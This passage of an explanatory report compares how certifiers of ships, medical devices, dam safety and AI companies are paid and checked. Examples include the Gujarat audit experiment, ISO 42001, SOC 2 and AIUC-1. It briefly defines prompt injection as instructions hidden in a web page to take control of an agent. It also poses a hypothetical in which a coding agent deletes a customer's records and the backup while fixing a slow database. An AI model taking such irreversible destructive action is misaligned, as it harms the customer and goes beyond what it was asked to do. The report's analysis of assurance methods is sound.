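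Classification probably contributed to this improvement, because the societies write and enforce many of the rules for hulls and machinery. But navigation, weather forecasts, crew training and ship design also improved, and nobody can compare the result with a world fleet that had no classification. The largest drop in spills came before the Erika sank, so the reforms that followed the sinking cannot explain it.

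### Reforms for classification societies

After the Erika sank, critics complained that owners could too easily "class-hop", or leave a strict society for a more lenient one. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* pointed out that four societies had classed the ship. When a ship changes societies, EU law now requires the old society to give the new one the ship's complete history. The new society may issue certificates only after the owner has completed all overdue surveys and repairs.

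This rule closes a gap, but it might not have saved the Erika. RINA had itself seen the bad condition of the tanks four months before it took over the ship's classification, so it needed better judgement about the repairs and the remaining steel more than fuller records.

The EU also tightened its supervision of the societies, most recently with a 2009 package of laws known as "Erika III". According to a French government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the package included closer monitoring of classification societies. The European Maritime Safety Agency, founded after the Erika disaster, inspects the societies' offices and checks samples of their work. The European Commission can fine a society or withdraw its recognition. A society can therefore be penalised for poor surveys before a ship sinks, which is an advantage over lawsuits that take decades.

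Large spills have become rarer since these reforms, but the EU also sped up the removal of old single-hull tankers at about the same time. The Prestige was already due to leave service in 2005, according to The Motorship. A fleet without such ships would have fewer spills even if surveyors worked as before, so the decline is better evidence for the ban on old tankers than for the supervision of classification societies. A stronger test of that supervision would be to have a second team re-survey a random sample of ships soon after their regular surveys and count the serious defects the first team missed.

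### Reforms for notified bodies

After the PIP scandal, the European Commission recommended in 2013 that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years and test samples of the products. Current medical device law requires these visits, but only every five years. A manufacturer could therefore run a fraud like PIP's for almost five years before the first surprise visit, although it could no longer prepare for a known inspection date. The law also requires sample testing during these visits, which addresses the weakness that PIP exploited most directly.

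From 2013, assessors from the Commission and other EU countries joined national authorities in examining notified bodies, so a body no longer answered only to its own government. The current law then required every body to apply for a new designation. About 80 notified bodies certified medical devices in 2012. Fewer than a dozen had the new designation at the end of 2019, and 53 had it by February 2026.

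This reform reduced the number of bodies that may certify devices. Some merged or gave up the work, and others lost part of their scope. A manufacturer now has fewer places to look for a lenient assessor, but the lower number does not show that the remaining bodies make better decisions. Some that left may have been competent but too small to afford the new requirements, and the loss of capacity contributed to long waits for certificates.

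A repeat of the fake-hip test would be a more direct measure. Regulators could send every notified body a file with the same hidden defects and publish how many each one found. For AI products, the file could include a test set that contains images from the training data, or a group of patients for whom the model performs badly. No such results are public, nor are figures on how many frauds the unannounced visits have uncovered. The tanker and PIP cases cannot show whether certifiers would be stricter if someone other than the shipowner or manufacturer paid them, but researchers in Gujarat tested this by experiment.

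## When the inspected company pays: the Brumadinho dam and an audit experiment in Gujarat

A company that chooses its own certifier can reward a lenient one with more work and leave a strict one, without offering a bribe or even complaining. If clients move to lenient certifiers, those certifiers will gradually do a larger share of the certification, even if no assessor ever changes an opinion to please a client.

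A certifier that would lose a client by refusing a certificate gains from leniency when

π*T* > *qL*,

where π is its yearly profit from the client, *T* is the number of years it expects to keep the client, *q* is the chance that someone discovers a false certificate, and *L* is what the discovery would cost the certifier. Suppose the client brings in a profit of €50,000 a year for five years, or €250,000 in total. If the chance of discovery is 1%, only a loss of more than €25 million makes honesty the better business. If the chance is 20%, anything over €1.25 million is enough. Reformers can therefore weaken the client's power to end the relationship, raise the chance of discovery or raise the penalty.

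Auditors aren't always lenient on purpose. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Penalties would do little to correct a bias that auditors don't notice.

### The dam at Brumadinho

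On 25 January 2019, a dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The dam held tailings, the wet waste left after the ore is separated out. About 12 million cubic metres of mud poured out and killed 270 people and two unborn babies. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. A Brazilian subsidiary of the German certifier TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable four months earlier, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), a statement by the human rights group ECCHR. TÜV SÜD is a different company from TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's implants.

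The dispute over the certificate centres on the dam's safety factor, which is the strength of the material divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor below 1 should fail, and engineers require a margin above 1 because they can only estimate the strength. The strength of tailings is difficult to estimate because they can liquefy. If something disturbs loose, wet tailings faster than the water can drain out, they can lose most of their strength and flow like a liquid.

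The same dam can therefore have very different safety factors. Suppose the load is 100 units, and the tailings can bear 150 if the water has time to drain but only 105 if it does not. The factor is 1.5 with drainage and 1.05 without it. An engineer who gets the lower result can refuse to certify the dam, look for a better way to estimate the strength, or accept a smaller margin.

The news site Por Dentro de Minas reports that state prosecutors allege people at Vale, and especially at TÜV SÜD, had known about an "alarming" safety factor for liquefaction for more than a year. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* summarises the allegation that TÜV SÜD then used new and faulty calculation methods to declare the dam safe. Engineers often improve their methods, so a change of method doesn't prove misconduct. The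 courts will have to decide whether the engineers thought the new method was more accurate or chose it because the dam would otherwise have failed the safety assessment.

### Pressure and other contracts

The most detailed allegations of pressure on auditors come from the US financial regulator, the SEC (2022), which sued Vale for misleading investors who trade its shares in the United States. The complaint alleges that Vale obtained eight false stability declarations for the dam between February 2016 and October 2018. Vale allegedly removed auditors who refused to cooperate and put pressure on others that the complaint calls "blackmail". One auditor allegedly promised declarations in exchange for lucrative contracts if Vale agreed to long-term repairs, which both knew could not remove the immediate danger.

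Vale denied the allegations (Insurance Journal, *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety*, 2022). It settled the case in 2023 for $55.9 million, so the allegations never went to trial.

In Por Dentro de Minas' *Delegado da PF diz que Vale mentiu em simulação na mina* (2024), the Brazilian state prosecutor Francisco Generoso also says that TÜV SÜD "inappropriately" held other contracts with Vale while it audited the dam, and had an interest in winning more. Such contracts increase π in the inequality. An auditor that would give up a small audit fee on principle may hesitate if a refusal also puts a large engineering contract at risk.

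One episode from the police investigation shows that a single refusal can achieve little. Brasil de Fato reports that TÜV SÜD was the contact between Vale and the contractor that was to drill into the dam. Alphageos declined the job because it disagreed with the decision not to use a hollow-stem auger, a drill that can work without pumping fluid into the ground. Another company, Fugro, accepted the job. Police experts concluded that Vale, TÜV SÜD and Fugro should have considered the best international practice, although Brazilian standards did not cover the subject.

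Victims suing TÜV SÜD argue that a refusal to certify the dam would have led to evacuations, limits on the mine's operation and public warnings. But a refusal protects people only if the regulator or the public learns of it. If Vale did remove uncooperative auditors, as the SEC alleged, it might have hired another one.

A client can also use a certificate to defend itself after an accident. According to Congresso em Foco's *Brumadinho Justiça aceita denúncia contra Vale Tüv Süd e 16 funcionários*, lawyers for Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, said that he had received information that all the dams were stable, and that auditors and international consultants had praised the work of Vale's technical staff. If this is true, the audits reassured the person with the most power to close the mine.

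### Nearly eight years without a verdict

In January 2026, Agência Brasil (2026) reported that no court had held anyone criminally responsible for the collapse. Preliminary hearings in the homicide case began in Belo Horizonte on 23 February and will run until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury. The defendants were then 11 former directors, managers and engineers of Vale and four employees of TÜV SÜD. Agência Brasil also reported that in April, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice reinstated the case against Schvartsman, which a lower court had dismissed for lack of evidence. That brought the number of defendants to 16, according to Mining.com's *Brazil court reinstates charges against former Vale CEO*. More than 160 witnesses are due to testify.

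Itabira Online reports that two separate cases deal with environmental crimes by Vale and TÜV SÜD. Brazil's federal comptroller has also brought an anti-corruption case against two TÜV SÜD companies. Its *Relatório Final* lists the accusations as sending fraudulent information to regulators and colluding over the stability declaration.

In Germany, more than 1,500 claimants are seeking about €600 million from TÜV SÜD, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (Pogust Goodhead, 2026), a press release by their law firm. The case has been before the Munich court since 2019, and the judges must apply Brazilian law. After hearings in May 2026, the court said it would hear a technical expert and witnesses, including TÜV SÜD employees. On 1 December, Nascimento (2026) reported in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho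 serão ouvidos* that engineers who certified the dam would testify in Munich.

Munich's public prosecutors expect to finish a separate criminal investigation in late 2026 or early 2027. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre writes that TÜV SÜD has expressed condolences but has not accepted responsibility.

Even a conviction would not show how much the method of payment mattered, because the engineers might have made the same decision if a public agency had paid them. To isolate the effect of payment, researchers need to compare auditors who do the same work but are paid in different ways.

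### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues made such a comparison in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its factories with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. Each factory hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings.

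Gujarat's audit system had formal safeguards. The regulator had to reapprove audit teams every two years, and each team could audit no more than 15 factories a year. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors for false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

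The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, auditors worked at randomly assigned factories and received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

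In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay therefore stayed at 45,000 rupees per audit.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked factories under the old system, whose auditors had not been warned. The results for all pollutants were as follows.

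| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | 240 | 233 |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Duflo and colleagues conclude that 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance, and that the new system reduced this share by about 80%. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, they hid about 65% of violations under the old system and about 14% under the new one.

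The old system's readings for soot and dust are especially suspicious. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the re-checks, only 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. Honest errors would have scattered the readings on both sides of the limit. A reading slightly below it satisfies the law without looking implausibly low.

Some audit firms (15 of 34 in the second year) worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the rules changed the auditors' behaviour and that the result did not come from hiring more honest firms. The pollution levels these firms reported were also closer to the re-checked levels under the new system, but chance could explain that difference (*p* = 0.12).

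### What happened to the pollution

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, describes this as a 28% fall.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the cuts came from the worst polluters. Those factories had the most to fear from more accurate audits because of how the regulator penalized violations. It rarely closed a factory or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but did so or threatened to in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

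The average also depends partly on several extremely dirty factories under the old system. If the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, the fall shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping them because those factories had histories of violations, which suggests that the extreme readings were real.

### Why nobody can say which change worked

The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination of random assignment, central payment, re-checks and bonuses would have meant splitting the factories into 16 groups of about 30, too small for reliable results.

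The changes also depend on one another. Central payment would achieve little if the factory could still choose a lenient auditor. Auditors who were randomly assigned but not paid a fixed, adequate fee would be tempted to skip measurements. If their pay rose without re-checks, they could keep the extra money as profit or pass it to the factory as a kickback. Re-checks alone would catch some false reports, but auditors known for leniency would still attract clients.

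There is some indirect evidence about two parts of the package, the bonuses and the re-checks. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might re-check them there too. But the researchers did not assign either change at random, so something else could have contributed.

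The experiment therefore does not show that changing only who pays would improve the certification of ships and medical devices. It also does not support relying on rotation alone, because Gujarat already had a three-year rotation limit when auditors were hiding most violations.

The size of the improvement may not carry over either. The Indian policy blog gulzar05 (2015) argues that the old audits were so bad that a long and expensive experiment was hardly necessary to show that independent ones would be better. The criticism is partly fair, since a classification society that gets 2% of its surveys wrong has much less room for improvement than auditors who invent readings. But the experiment also measured how many reports were false and showed that the same firms could do much better. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might weaken over time, for example if auditors began to collude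 with those who re-check them.

### Do reputation and liability keep certifiers honest?

Certifiers often argue, with good reason, that a certificate is valuable only if people trust it, so a large firm with thousands of clients would be foolish to risk its reputation for one of them. In their argument, the *L* in the inequality is so large that honesty is more profitable even when discovery is unlikely.

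Duflo and colleagues found some support for this in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They expect the effect to be stronger in markets with a few large firms, which would include ship classification. TÜV SÜD also lost business over Brumadinho, since it no longer offers dam safety inspections, according to Claims Journal (2021).

However, buyers differ in what they consider a good reputation. A shipowner who needs cheap insurance wants a certifier that insurers trust, while a factory that only has to satisfy a legal requirement may prefer one known to be lenient. Reputation therefore works best when someone who would suffer from a false certificate can tell good certifiers from bad ones and refuse the bad ones' certificates.

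Credit rating agencies suggest that size and fame are not enough to keep an assurer independent. A few well-known firms dominate the business in the United States, and the companies they rate usually pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency appeared to have more business at stake.

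Liability is a slow and uncertain deterrent. The managers who approve a certificate may have retired by the time a court rules on it, as the cases over Brumadinho and the tankers show. A certifier may also pay only a small part of the damage, as RINA did after the Erika sank. Even a huge potential loss cannot deter people who are convinced the accident won't happen. Vale had more to lose than its auditor, and the collapse cut its market value by over $4 billion, according to the SEC.

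Reputation and liability probably prevent many false certificates, but nobody sees the cases in which a certifier insisted on repairs. Both deterrents work best alongside re-checks, because a penalty of any size has more effect when discovery is likely.

### Which remedies are in force

Gujarat adopted part of the experiment as policy. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to factories at random across the state, so neither the auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Factories pay a fixed price. J-PAL gives no figures on whether these audits are as accurate as those in the experiment.

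India followed with national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules also require random assignment and bar auditors from projects where they have financial or family links or have worked as consultants. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs a central fund for fees, rotation of auditors and repeat audits by regulators. Without such a fund, the audited company may still control when and whether the auditor gets paid.

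For ships, medical devices and AI, European law mostly limits conflicts of interest without removing the client's choice:

| Remedy | Ships | Medical devices | High-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the client chooses the certifier | No | No | Only for a few systems, through the European Commission |
| Someone other than the client pays | No | No | No |
| Public bodies check the certifier's work | Yes, including samples | Yes, including joint inspections by EU and national experts | Yes, once bodies are at work |
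| Certifiers earn more for accuracy | No | No | No |
| Rules make it harder to shop around | The old society passes on the ship's history | Manufacturers may not apply to two bodies at once | Providers may not apply to two bodies at once |

The checks in the third row differ from those in Gujarat, where the engineering colleges went back to the factory and measured again. An inspector who reads a sample of survey reports can find missing measurements or poor reasoning, but may not notice that a measurement is false.

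In September 2026, ABS, DNV and RINA voluntarily became the first classification societies to join the Maritime Anti-Corruption Network, an association of shipping companies and others, after its members voted in April to admit them (Falk (2026), in *MACN welcomes ABS, DNV and RINA as its first classification society members*). The network expects them to share information and join its anti-corruption projects. Its chairman, Øistein Jensen, called integrity "a business issue that requires action" (Strong (2026), in *Anti-corruption boost as classification societies join forces*).

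Membership in the network may help surveyors who face demands for bribes, and members can warn one another about corrupt practices, but it does not change who chooses or pays the society. A shipowner can move to a more lenient society to save on repairs without bribing anyone, and the network's announcement contains no measure against that.

Random assignment would be harder for complex products than for pollution audits. An assessor may need months to understand a ship's control system or a medical device, and only some notified bodies have the right expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a client. An authority could, for example, pick a notified body at random from those qualified for a type of AI device, set the fee, and keep the assignment in place for five years. The manufacturer could no longer choose a specialist it trusts,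 and a slow body would have less reason to speed up.

Re-checks would fit more easily into the existing system, because clients could keep their certifiers. If 10% of a certifier's certificates were wrong, an authority would have to re-check 29 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones, assuming each re-check reliably detects an error. This would be expensive for ships, where each re-check means sending people into tanks with measuring equipment. For software that reads X-rays, an authority could keep a secret collection of labelled images and run every certified product on it, including each retrained version.

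## Management-system certificates held by AI companies

Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, already buy certificates and audit reports from private firms. Most of these documents cover the company's procedures rather than its models. The main one is a certificate of compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI. Business customers also ask for SOC 2 reports on security. A newer private scheme, AIUC-1, includes tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software.

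### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a company

ISO 42001 applies the approach of ISO 9001, the quality standard, to AI. It requires a company to have an "AI management system". ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard for certifiers, defines this as the parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for AI, together with the processes for achieving them (ISO, 2025). In practice, it consists of things like a written policy, a list of risks, named people responsible for them, and records of what those people did.

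An annex to the standard contains 38 controls, or safeguards, under nine objectives, according to Nexurion's vendor guide, *ISO/IEC 42001*. Each company using the standard decides which controls apply to it and lists them in a "statement of applicability". Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, which announces Google's own certificate, acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

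This flexibility lets the same standard fit a hospital that uses scheduling software and a company that trains large language models. It also means two certified developers can have very different safeguards. One might test each new model for two months before release and the other for two days, and both could pass if they had assessed the risks and followed their own plans.

### What the auditor samples

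India's accreditation body for certifiers uses a checklist that reproduces the rules for these audits. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) combines ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers, with the additional requirements of ISO 42006. A certificate normally lasts three years:

| Audit | Timing | What the auditor does |
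|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Before certification | Studies the design of the system, including the AI policy and risk assessment, and judges whether the company is ready |
| Stage 2 | Before certification | Checks whether the system works and the company follows its own policies and procedures |
| Surveillance | Every calendar year, the first within 12 months | Reviews changes, complaints, earlier faults and selected parts of the system |
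| Recertification | Third year | Assesses the whole system again |

As in an ISO 9001 audit, the auditors see only a sample of the company's work, and they must tell the company at the closing meeting that sampling makes their conclusions uncertain. Suppose a developer made 200 changes to its models in a year and skipped the required risk assessment for ten of them. An auditor who picks ten changes at random has a 59% chance of picking none of the lapses.

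If the auditors find a serious failure to meet the standard, called a major nonconformity, the company must correct it before it can get the certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. The certifier agrees the audit dates with the company in advance and tells it who the auditors will be. It may make unannounced visits, for example to investigate a complaint, but the rules don't require regular ones.

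A developer may also withhold source code, raw data or other confidential material. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the system adequately without it, and if it can't, the audit may not go ahead until the developer grants access. The EU AI Act puts notified bodies in a stronger position by giving them a right to relevant training and test data.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of the certifier

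ISO 42006, published in July 2025, bars certifiers from advising their ISO 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also may not carry out clients' internal audits under another name or outsource their own certification audits. An annex sets out how to calculate the audit time, which the certifier may divide among the team but not reduce. This should make it harder to win clients with a cheap, hurried audit, a problem that the low fees in Gujarat illustrated.

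Each auditor needs a university-level education and four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, but only one year related to AI. The auditor must also have completed 24 hours of relevant training and have some experience auditing management systems. For up to two years after the year of publication, a team leader may count three information-security audits in place of three AI audits.

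These requirements seem reasonable for an auditor judging whether a company follows its procedures, but they would be thin for one judging whether a safety test could detect a dangerous ability in a new model. The audit team as a whole must understand machine learning and the client's products, so a certifier could add a specialist, but the specialist would still be auditing the management system.

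Certifiers also need insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' revenue. NABCB's checklist states that this is "not product liability". The cover is for damage resulting from a client's failure to meet its organisational obligations under ISO 42001, so someone harmed by a faulty model could not assume the certifier's policy would pay.

### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its ISO 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025. According to Anthropic (2025), the American audit firm Schellman issued it under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). The certificate therefore has the same chain of supervision as a factory's ISO 9001 certificate. Schellman carried out the audit before ISO 42006 existed, so that standard's requirements for auditors did not apply.

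Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation that it had a "comprehensive framework" for dealing with the risks of its AI systems. It listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as one element of the framework. An auditor can confirm that a company has a testing procedure and follows it. But the announcement doesn't name any model that Schellman tested or include test results, and the audit rules don't require auditors to run a model.

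The announcement does not state the certificate's scope and refers readers to Anthropic's Trust Center. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register of cloud companies, confirms which standard the certificate is for but does not give its scope. Anthropic lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and has a separate page for consumer products. A customer would need to read the certificate itself to learn which activities it covers.

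On the normal three-year cycle, the certificate would run until about January 2028. Anthropic can release new models in the meantime without a new certificate. It must promptly tell the certifier about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in the rules include new owners, new key staff and major changes to processes, but not new models. A model that forced the company to change its procedures would presumably count.

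### Other developers

Several of the largest AI companies now have ISO 42001 certificates or describe their systems as certified:

| Company | Published scope | Certifier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | Not stated |
| Google | Google Cloud, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Mastermind |
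| Amazon Web Services | Four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models | Not stated |
| IBM | Granite, its family of open models | Schellman |

The details come from the companies' own pages, including OpenAI's *Security & privacy* and announcements by Microsoft, AWS and IBM. OpenAI's scope is unusually broad because it includes the models as well as the products, though the certificate covers only how OpenAI manages them. Google's published scope includes the Gemini app but does not mention the development of the Gemini models.

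Some descriptions of these certificates blur the difference between a certified company and a certified model. IBM writes that its certificate validates that Granite "aligns with internationally recognized best practices for safe and responsible AI". A reader could easily take this as an assessment of the models themselves. The audit rules bar companies from using a management-system certificate to imply that a product is certified, and ISO 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise product labels.

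IBM completed the certification process in under three months with no nonconformities, and AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. These results could reflect good management, since both companies had long experience with similar audits. They could also mean that a company with a large compliance department finds the standard easy to meet. Outsiders would need to know how many records the auditors sampled and how often other applicants fail to judge between these explanations.

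The same family of standards also allows AI products to be certified. ISO notes that a product certifier working to ISO/IEC 17065 can use an ISO 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, to avoid repeating tests. The certifier would still need requirements for the product itself, such as the minimum detection rate for man-overboard systems. There is no agreed equivalent for a model that can answer questions on any subject.

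### SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls over the data it holds for customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers customers a Type 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026.

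Unlike a certificate, a Type 2 report describes the tests the auditor ran and any exceptions the auditor found. A bank that wants to use ChatGPT can therefore see, for example, whether OpenAI removed former employees' access on time. The public usually can't read the report, because companies share it only with customers and others who have a reason to see it.

SOC 2 has five categories of criteria, and OpenAI's report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. It leaves out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. That category comes closest to product quality, although the accountants would need a definition of accurate processing to apply it to a chatbot's answers. The report covers only ChatGPT's business services and the API through which developers use the models. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists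 eight business products, six of which are in scope for SOC 2 and the ISO standards on information security and privacy.

Preparing for these audits takes a lot of work, and start-ups now sell software that collects the evidence automatically. One of them is Delve, founded in 2023. According to the business magazine Inc., Delve promised to get companies through the process in days instead of weeks or months, and one of its founders said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers.

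In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and certificates under ISO 27001, the information-security standard. The whistleblower also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. In *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the security research firm IANS treats these claims as unproven. The firm warns that if certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal consequences.

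Speed alone is not evidence of fraud, because software can retrieve a year of access logs in seconds and may make fewer mistakes than an employee taking screenshots. But automation can weaken an auditor's independence when the software company also finds the auditor's clients. Suppose an audit firm makes $2,000 in profit per client and gets 300 clients a year through one platform. A strict report on one of those clients could put $600,000 a year at risk if it annoyed the software company, compared with $2,000 if the firm had found that client itself.

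A customer can look up many accredited ISO certificates in IAF CertSearch, a public database. A search would expose a forged certificate, but a real one from a careless auditor would look the same as any other.

### AIUC-1 and insurance for AI agents

AIUC-1 comes closer to product certification because it includes tests of a working AI agent. Its creator, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched publicly in July 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) describes its business as combining a standard, audits and liability insurance. Schellman writes that experts from Anthropic founded AIUC and that it developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE.

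AIUC first helps the agent's developer to close gaps in its policies and technical safeguards. It then attacks the agent in realistic scenarios, according to Schellman, which carries out the final audit. The tests look for several kinds of failure, including:

- hallucinations, in which the agent makes up information
- prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message to take control of the agent
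- leaks of confidential data
- unsafe tool calls, such as deleting a file or sending money without permission

Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent's developer meets the standard. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page offers certification too.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, has an AIUC-1 certificate for its voice agents. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports the company's claim that the certificate allowed "leading insurers" to offer it AI-specific cover. Its platform runs more than three million agents for tasks such as customer support and sales. If each agent had one conversation a day and made a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 conversations, there would be 300 serious mistakes a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 conversations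 without a serious mistake, drawn at random from ordinary use. Adversarial tests can reveal weaknesses that ordinary conversations would rarely trigger, but they do not measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

AIUC has a possible conflict of interest because it owns the standard, helps clients meet it, runs the technical tests and sells the insurance. Under ISO 42006, a management-system certifier could not advise its own clients in this way. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor, which separates the final decision from the advice. But if Schellman relies on AIUC's test results and the attacks used in those tests were too easy, an honest review could still lead to a certificate for a vulnerable agent.

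The argument for linking certificates to insurance is that an insurer loses money when a certified agent causes harm. This incentive is an advantage over a certifier that earns its fee whether or not the product fails. The underwriters at Lloyd's coffee house had the same incentive when they graded ships in the 1760s. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers would track where agents go wrong and could require companies to take certain steps.

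The advantage depends on who bears the losses. If AIUC passes most of the risk to other insurers and keeps a commission, it gains from selling more policies and loses little from a bad one. Insurers also care only about losses up to the policy's limit, and they can make money on risky products by charging more. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected annual cost is $20,000, so an insurer with many such clients could profit from a $40,000 annual premium without making the agents safer. A customer who learns that an agent is insured therefore knows that an insurer has priced its risk, but not whether the risk is low.

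### What each would reveal about a deleted database

Suppose a developer has all three kinds of assurance and sells an agent that writes and repairs software. A customer asks the agent to fix a slow database. The agent decides that old records are causing the delay and deletes them, along with the backup. It had permission to change the database, and no attacker was involved.

| Assurance | What it might have revealed beforehand | What it would probably have missed |
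|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 certificate | Nobody had assessed the risk of giving agents this access, or staff had skipped a required test | The agent's tendency to delete data |
| SOC 2 report | The developer had poor controls over access or backups on its own systems | A harmful action that the agent had permission to take |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The agent deleted data during a test of unsafe tool calls | The same behaviour in a situation the testers did not try |

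An ISO auditor's chance of discovering that an AI agent makes unwanted deletions depends on the developer's paperwork. If the developer had identified unwanted deletion as a risk and required a test for it, the auditor could ask for the results. If nobody had thought of the risk, an auditor who knows agents well might ask why it was missing. The auditor would not normally discover the problem by testing the agent, for example by giving it a slow database to repair.

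An ISO 42001 certificate would be more useful after the incident. ISO 42006 requires the audit team to be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. At the next surveillance audit, the team would check how the developer handled the complaint and what it changed. If the developer had ignored ten similar complaints, the certifier could suspend the certificate.

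An AI developer could keep its management-system certificate after an incident if it had followed its procedures, investigated the incident and corrected the cause, just as a factory certified to ISO 9001 could keep its certificate after making a faulty valve. The public might never learn what the auditors concluded, because their findings are confidential unless the company agrees to release them or the law requires it.

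### Do sound procedures lead to safer models?

Certifiers can make a good case that procedures matter even if nobody tests the product. A company that records complaints and looks for their causes is more likely to notice that an agent keeps deleting data. A rule that someone must approve each release makes it harder for a team under pressure to skip tests, and an annual outside audit gives managers a reason to keep enforcing the rule. These benefits do not require the auditor to understand how a model works.

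The case for relying on management-system certificates is strongest for failures that a company already knows how to prevent and weaker for faults that it cannot detect. This is why Adelard doubts that good process gives as much confidence in machine learning as in ordinary software. A developer might carefully follow a test procedure that misses a model's most dangerous behaviour. Procedures also give little protection against deliberate deception, as PIP showed when it sold fraudulent breast implants under a certified quality system.

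A fair test of the certifiers' case would separate the effect of certification from the kind of company that seeks it. Careful companies may be more likely to apply, so certified companies could have fewer incidents than others even if the audits changed nothing. Researchers could compare each company's incidents before and after certification, but developers' models and customers change so quickly that the earlier years would be a poor guide. Companies that start to record incidents properly may also appear to get worse, because they count failures they used to overlook.

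So many leading developers are certified that the certificate does little to help a customer choose between them. The audit reports would be more informative, particularly if they listed the nonconformities and the tests that each company requires before releasing a model. Finding out how the models behave requires testing them, as outside evaluators do in separate safety audits of frontier developers.

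## Third-party audits of general-purpose models

An auditor can certify an AI developer under ISO 42001 without running any of its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes much more extensive audits, in which outside experts would test the leading developers' models, read internal records and interview staff, then report whether the companies' claims about safety and security are true.

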